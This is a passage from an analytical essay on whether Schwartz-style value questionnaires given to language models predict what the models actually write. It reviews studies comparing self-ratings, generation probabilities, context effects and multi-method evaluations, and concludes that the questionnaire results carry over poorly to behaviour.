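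Segerer offers the main evidence that a model's country of origin matters. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower than ChatGPT and Gemini did, which Segerer links to collectivist culture. However, the 95 per cent interval for this effect (−5.28 to −0.10) only just excluded zero, and DeepSeek showed no special preference for self-transcendence. Segerer acknowledges that the company may instead have trained DeepSeek to avoid presenting itself as an agent with its own aims, which would fit its remarks about having no ambitions. The Value Compass report attributes the general Western tilt to Western training data and to text translated from English, but a survey of finished models can't test that explanation.

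The evidence that models differ from each other is stronger than the evidence about how far they are from people. In the Value Compass results, models from the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, have similar profiles, and the differences between families are larger. Didenko and colleagues tested whether such differences persist when the test conditions change. They gave twenty models scenarios with two defensible options and scored the answers on two cultural dimensions that are not part of Schwartz's theory. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move a model's score by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. A company choosing between two chatbots could therefore learn something from their relative scores, if both had answered the same questions under the same conditions.

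## Whether the answers predict what models do

A company can use value profiles to choose between two chatbots only if the profiles carry over to ordinary conversations. Researchers who measured what models write found that it agreed only loosely with the models' self-ratings. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues had earlier concluded that the profiles do carry over, on the weak evidence that the models' answers were consistent and matched their choices in two dilemmas.

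### What the 2024 study measured

The team asked each model to rate the personality its creators wanted it to have, which they described as asking "what values guided the LLM's programmers". A model could answer that from what it has learned about the company's public aims. For example, the article mentions the maxim that AI should be "helpful, honest, harmless". A model that had learned this maxim would probably give high ratings to items about caring for others and low ratings to items about giving orders, however it behaved in conversation.

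Companies train models towards their stated aims, so the answers might match the models' behaviour. But we can't assume the training worked, because that is part of what the questionnaire was supposed to test.

The high alphas don't solve this problem. Pooling the four models' runs can raise alpha whenever the models differ consistently, and they could differ consistently just by repeating descriptions of themselves from their training. A disposition should also show up in different circumstances, but every run used a fresh conversation, the same 57 items and nearly the same instruction.

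All four models always made the same choices in the dilemmas, so any trait they shared, such as being built by American companies, would have predicted the answers equally well. The team chose the values on which the models differed most from people, but benevolence and conformity, on which the models differed from each other, would have made a better test.

### Changing the context

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, object to treating a language model as an individual at all. They argue that a model has learned many perspectives from many writers, and that each prompt brings out one of them. To test this, they gave GPT-3.5 an older version of Schwartz's questionnaire in contexts that had nothing to do with values:

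- after a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke
- after a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music, such as jazz or gospel
- in different text formats, such as a chat, a Python program or a LaTeX document

The researchers repeated the questionnaire 50 times in each context, shuffling the answer options. The topic of conversation and the text format each significantly affected the scores for all ten values, and the music paragraphs affected every score except power. GPT-3.5 scored lower on benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the questions appeared as C++ code than when they appeared in a chat.

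Hadar-Shoval and colleagues cite this work when they reply that people can also answer as someone from another culture would and still have their own values. That is a fair reply to the finding that models can play roles on request. But a paragraph about jazz changed GPT-3.5's answers without any request to play a role, and we wouldn't expect such a paragraph to change how much a person values security.

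With 50 repetitions, even a small shift can be statistically significant, but Kovač and colleagues report that the shifts were larger than those people show over years of development.

*Stick to your Role!* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that models from the Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families expressed more stable values across conversation topics than Llama 2 and Phi models did. When the models played different characters, how the characters ranked relative to each other on each value was unstable, and became less stable as conversations grew longer. This is a concern for counselling, where a company might have its chatbot play one character throughout a long conversation.

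### Measuring replies instead of ratings

Researchers can also look for values in models' replies to users, but labelling those values by eye is unreliable. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) checked samples from two labelled datasets and found that only 5 per cent of the texts in one and 10 per cent in the other appealed to people who held the labelled values.

They therefore built a new set by taking 104 real queries from chatbot users, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby and having GPT-4o write five replies to each. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts and filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing security if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much the raters cared about security.

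Han and colleagues asked 44 models to rate the same replies. The models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Their universalism score was about neutral, although models usually rate universalism near the top on the questionnaire.

These were still self-ratings. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) used the replies to build generation-probability profiles, which depend on how likely a model is to write each reply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because this number is tiny, researchers use its logarithm, which is negative and closer to zero for likelier replies.

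Song and colleagues scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the replies that express it, first within each query and then across queries. Suppose one query has two benevolent replies, with log-probabilities of −150 and −170, and another has one, at −140. The first query averages −160, so the benevolence score is (−160 − 140) ÷ 2 = −150. This score matters only for where it ranks benevolence among the model's ten values.

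The team tested eight open models, two sizes each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They also gave them the 40-item and 21-item versions of the questionnaire. The average rank correlation between the two versions was 0.74, but between the 40-item version and the generation-probability profile it was only 0.31. Individual models ranged from −0.08 to 0.72. GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.27, was close to the average:

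| Value | Rank on the 40-item questionnaire | Rank by generation probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benevolence | 1 | 2 |
| Universalism | 2 | 1 |
| Self-direction | 3 | 9 |
| Conformity | 4 | 5 |
| Security | 5 | 7 |
| Tradition | 6 | 10 |
| Hedonism | 7 (tied) | 8 |
| Power | 7 (tied) | 3 |
| Achievement | 9 | 4 |
| Stimulation | 10 | 6 |

In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower by generation probability than on the questionnaire, and power ranked higher. The rise in power is less striking because seven of the models had ranked it last on the questionnaire, so it could not fall. Still, power ranked anywhere from third to ninth by generation probability, so models' low self-reported power scores are a poor guide to these replies. The questionnaire was a better guide to universalism, which ranked in the top three for seven models.

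These ranks depend partly on the length of the replies. Each extra token lowers a reply's total probability, so long replies score badly whatever values they express. When Song and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities per token instead, the correlation with the 40-item questionnaire fell from 0.31 to −0.04. It is therefore fairly certain that the two methods disagree, but the exact order of values in the replies remains uncertain.

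The method is also limited because it scores replies that GPT-4o wrote, which the tested model might never write itself. To check this, the team had each model write ten replies of its own to every query. The most likely of the five fixed replies typically ranked fourth among the 15, so the fixed replies were not wildly improbable. The method also requires token probabilities, which is why the team used open models. Outsiders often can't get these probabilities for commercial chatbots, though developers could apply the method to their own.

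Some of the links between replies and values probably arose by chance. About 46 people rated each reply, and at that sample size a correlation of at least 0.3 occurs by chance about 2 per cent of the time. Across 520 replies and ten values, that would produce roughly 110 false links, compared with the 286 links Song and colleagues used in total. False links would make any model's replies look less coherent.

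The team therefore checked whether people's questionnaire answers predict how strongly they identify with these replies. They used ratings from 559 of the participants, identified links between profiles and ratings in four-fifths of them and tested those links on the remaining fifth, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. People identified more with replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. The effect was statistically clear but small, with a partial correlation of 0.060, which corresponds to about 0.4 per cent of the variation in ratings. Because people rated replies they were shown rather than writing their own, there is no human figure to compare with the models' 0.31.

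### Why the questionnaire answers are so consistent

On the 40-item questionnaire, the value an item measures explained an average of 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent expected by chance. For the generation probabilities, the figure was about 4 per cent, no better than chance. People's ratings of the replies did show some grouping by value, so the replies themselves don't explain the low figure.

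Song and colleagues think the questionnaire answers are consistent largely because models can tell what the items measure. They asked the models whether each item measured a given value or personality trait, and scored the answers with F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.69 for the 40-item questionnaire but 0.09 for the replies. A model that recognises that several items are about caring for others can give them all the same high rating, and companies train models to sound caring.

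To test this explanation, the team reworded the items to make their subject less obvious. In a personality questionnaire, for example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The personality answers became less consistent in all eight models. For values, the share of variation explained fell from 53 to 43 per cent, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). The rewording may have been too mild to test the idea properly, since the models' F1 score for recognising the values fell only from 0.70 to 0.63.

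The team also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning raised the share of variation explained from 42 to 61 per cent on the original items, but made no difference on the reworded ones. It also raised the questionnaire scores for socially approved values in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the matching scores for replies rose in seven and fell in five. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues suspected that alignment had shaped the models' profiles. The questionnaire results support this, but tuning changed the replies differently.

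Song and colleagues found a similar gap when models played characters. They assigned seven models a gender, age group, political orientation or level of education, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.60 for the 40-item questionnaire and −0.03 for the generation probabilities. For a character aged 20 to 39, the similarity was 0.95 on the questionnaire and −0.26 in the replies. Rozen and colleagues found that assigning characters makes questionnaire answers more human-like, but the improvement may not extend to what the models write.

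Questionnaire answers may also reflect how a model talks about itself. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, empathy and well-being. They summarised each model's answers to a questionnaire in one score and found that a single component explained 47.1 per cent of the variance in these scores. It should explain far less if the questionnaires measured 45 separate traits.

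To interpret the component, the team had three psychology students rate 289 of the items without seeing any model's answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items that imply an inner life and less with items that make the respondent look good. Six rated properties, including these two, explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items in how strongly they correlated with the component. Models from the same company could also score far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

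The 47.1 per cent covers many kinds of questionnaire, so it doesn't measure how much of a Schwartz profile comes from this tendency. But the tendency could still affect one. A model that denies having experiences will probably reject items about enjoying life's pleasures. This lowers its hedonism score, and mean-centring then raises its scores on the other values. Two models could therefore have different value profiles mainly because one is more likely to claim feelings.

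### Asking the same models in four ways

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared several methods on 35 model configurations, including both base and instruction-tuned models. Each configuration received the 40-item questionnaire and 5,144 situations, ranging from everyday dilemmas to decisions about AI. For each situation, the model rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them and wrote an answer of its own. A program then scored the values in the written answers. These are the average ranks of seven of the ten values:

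| Value | Questionnaire | Rating responses | Choosing between responses | Writing an answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Each column covers 14 to 34 configurations, because many models, especially base models, gave unusable answers to some tasks. This could account for some of the differences between columns, but the methods also disagree within the same model. For the 14 configurations with both a questionnaire profile and a written-answer profile, the median rank correlation between the two was only 0.037.

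The program found universalism in only 4.5 per cent of the written answers, but almost all of those supported it, so its fall from second to ninth does not mean that the models opposed it. A value's rank depends partly on what the situations are about, since few answers to someone considering a divorce will mention equality or the environment.

The ranking of values also depends on the program used to score the answers. Chetvergov and colleagues scored the same written answers in five ways. One ranked universalism first, while the main one, used for the table, ranked it second to last. The program that best matched human annotators on a sample of the answers ranked it in neither the top three nor the bottom two. Song and colleagues' method, which is also based on replies, ranked universalism near the top and moved power up from the bottom. These methods give different results from each other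 as well as from the questionnaire, so none of them can be treated as the true profile for judging the rest.

The models were more consistent when the tasks resembled each other. In all 17 configurations with enough data, models tended to choose the response they had earlier rated higher, and in ten the result passed all the team's checks. In those ten, models chose the higher-rated response about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Models also strongly preferred their own answers to the ready-made ones, although changing the order of the options altered some choices.

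A model's ratings can predict its choices when it rates and chooses between the same responses to the same situation. A clinic that wants to know how a chatbot would advise a patient torn between family and career would probably learn more by testing it on such cases than by giving it Schwartz's questionnaire.
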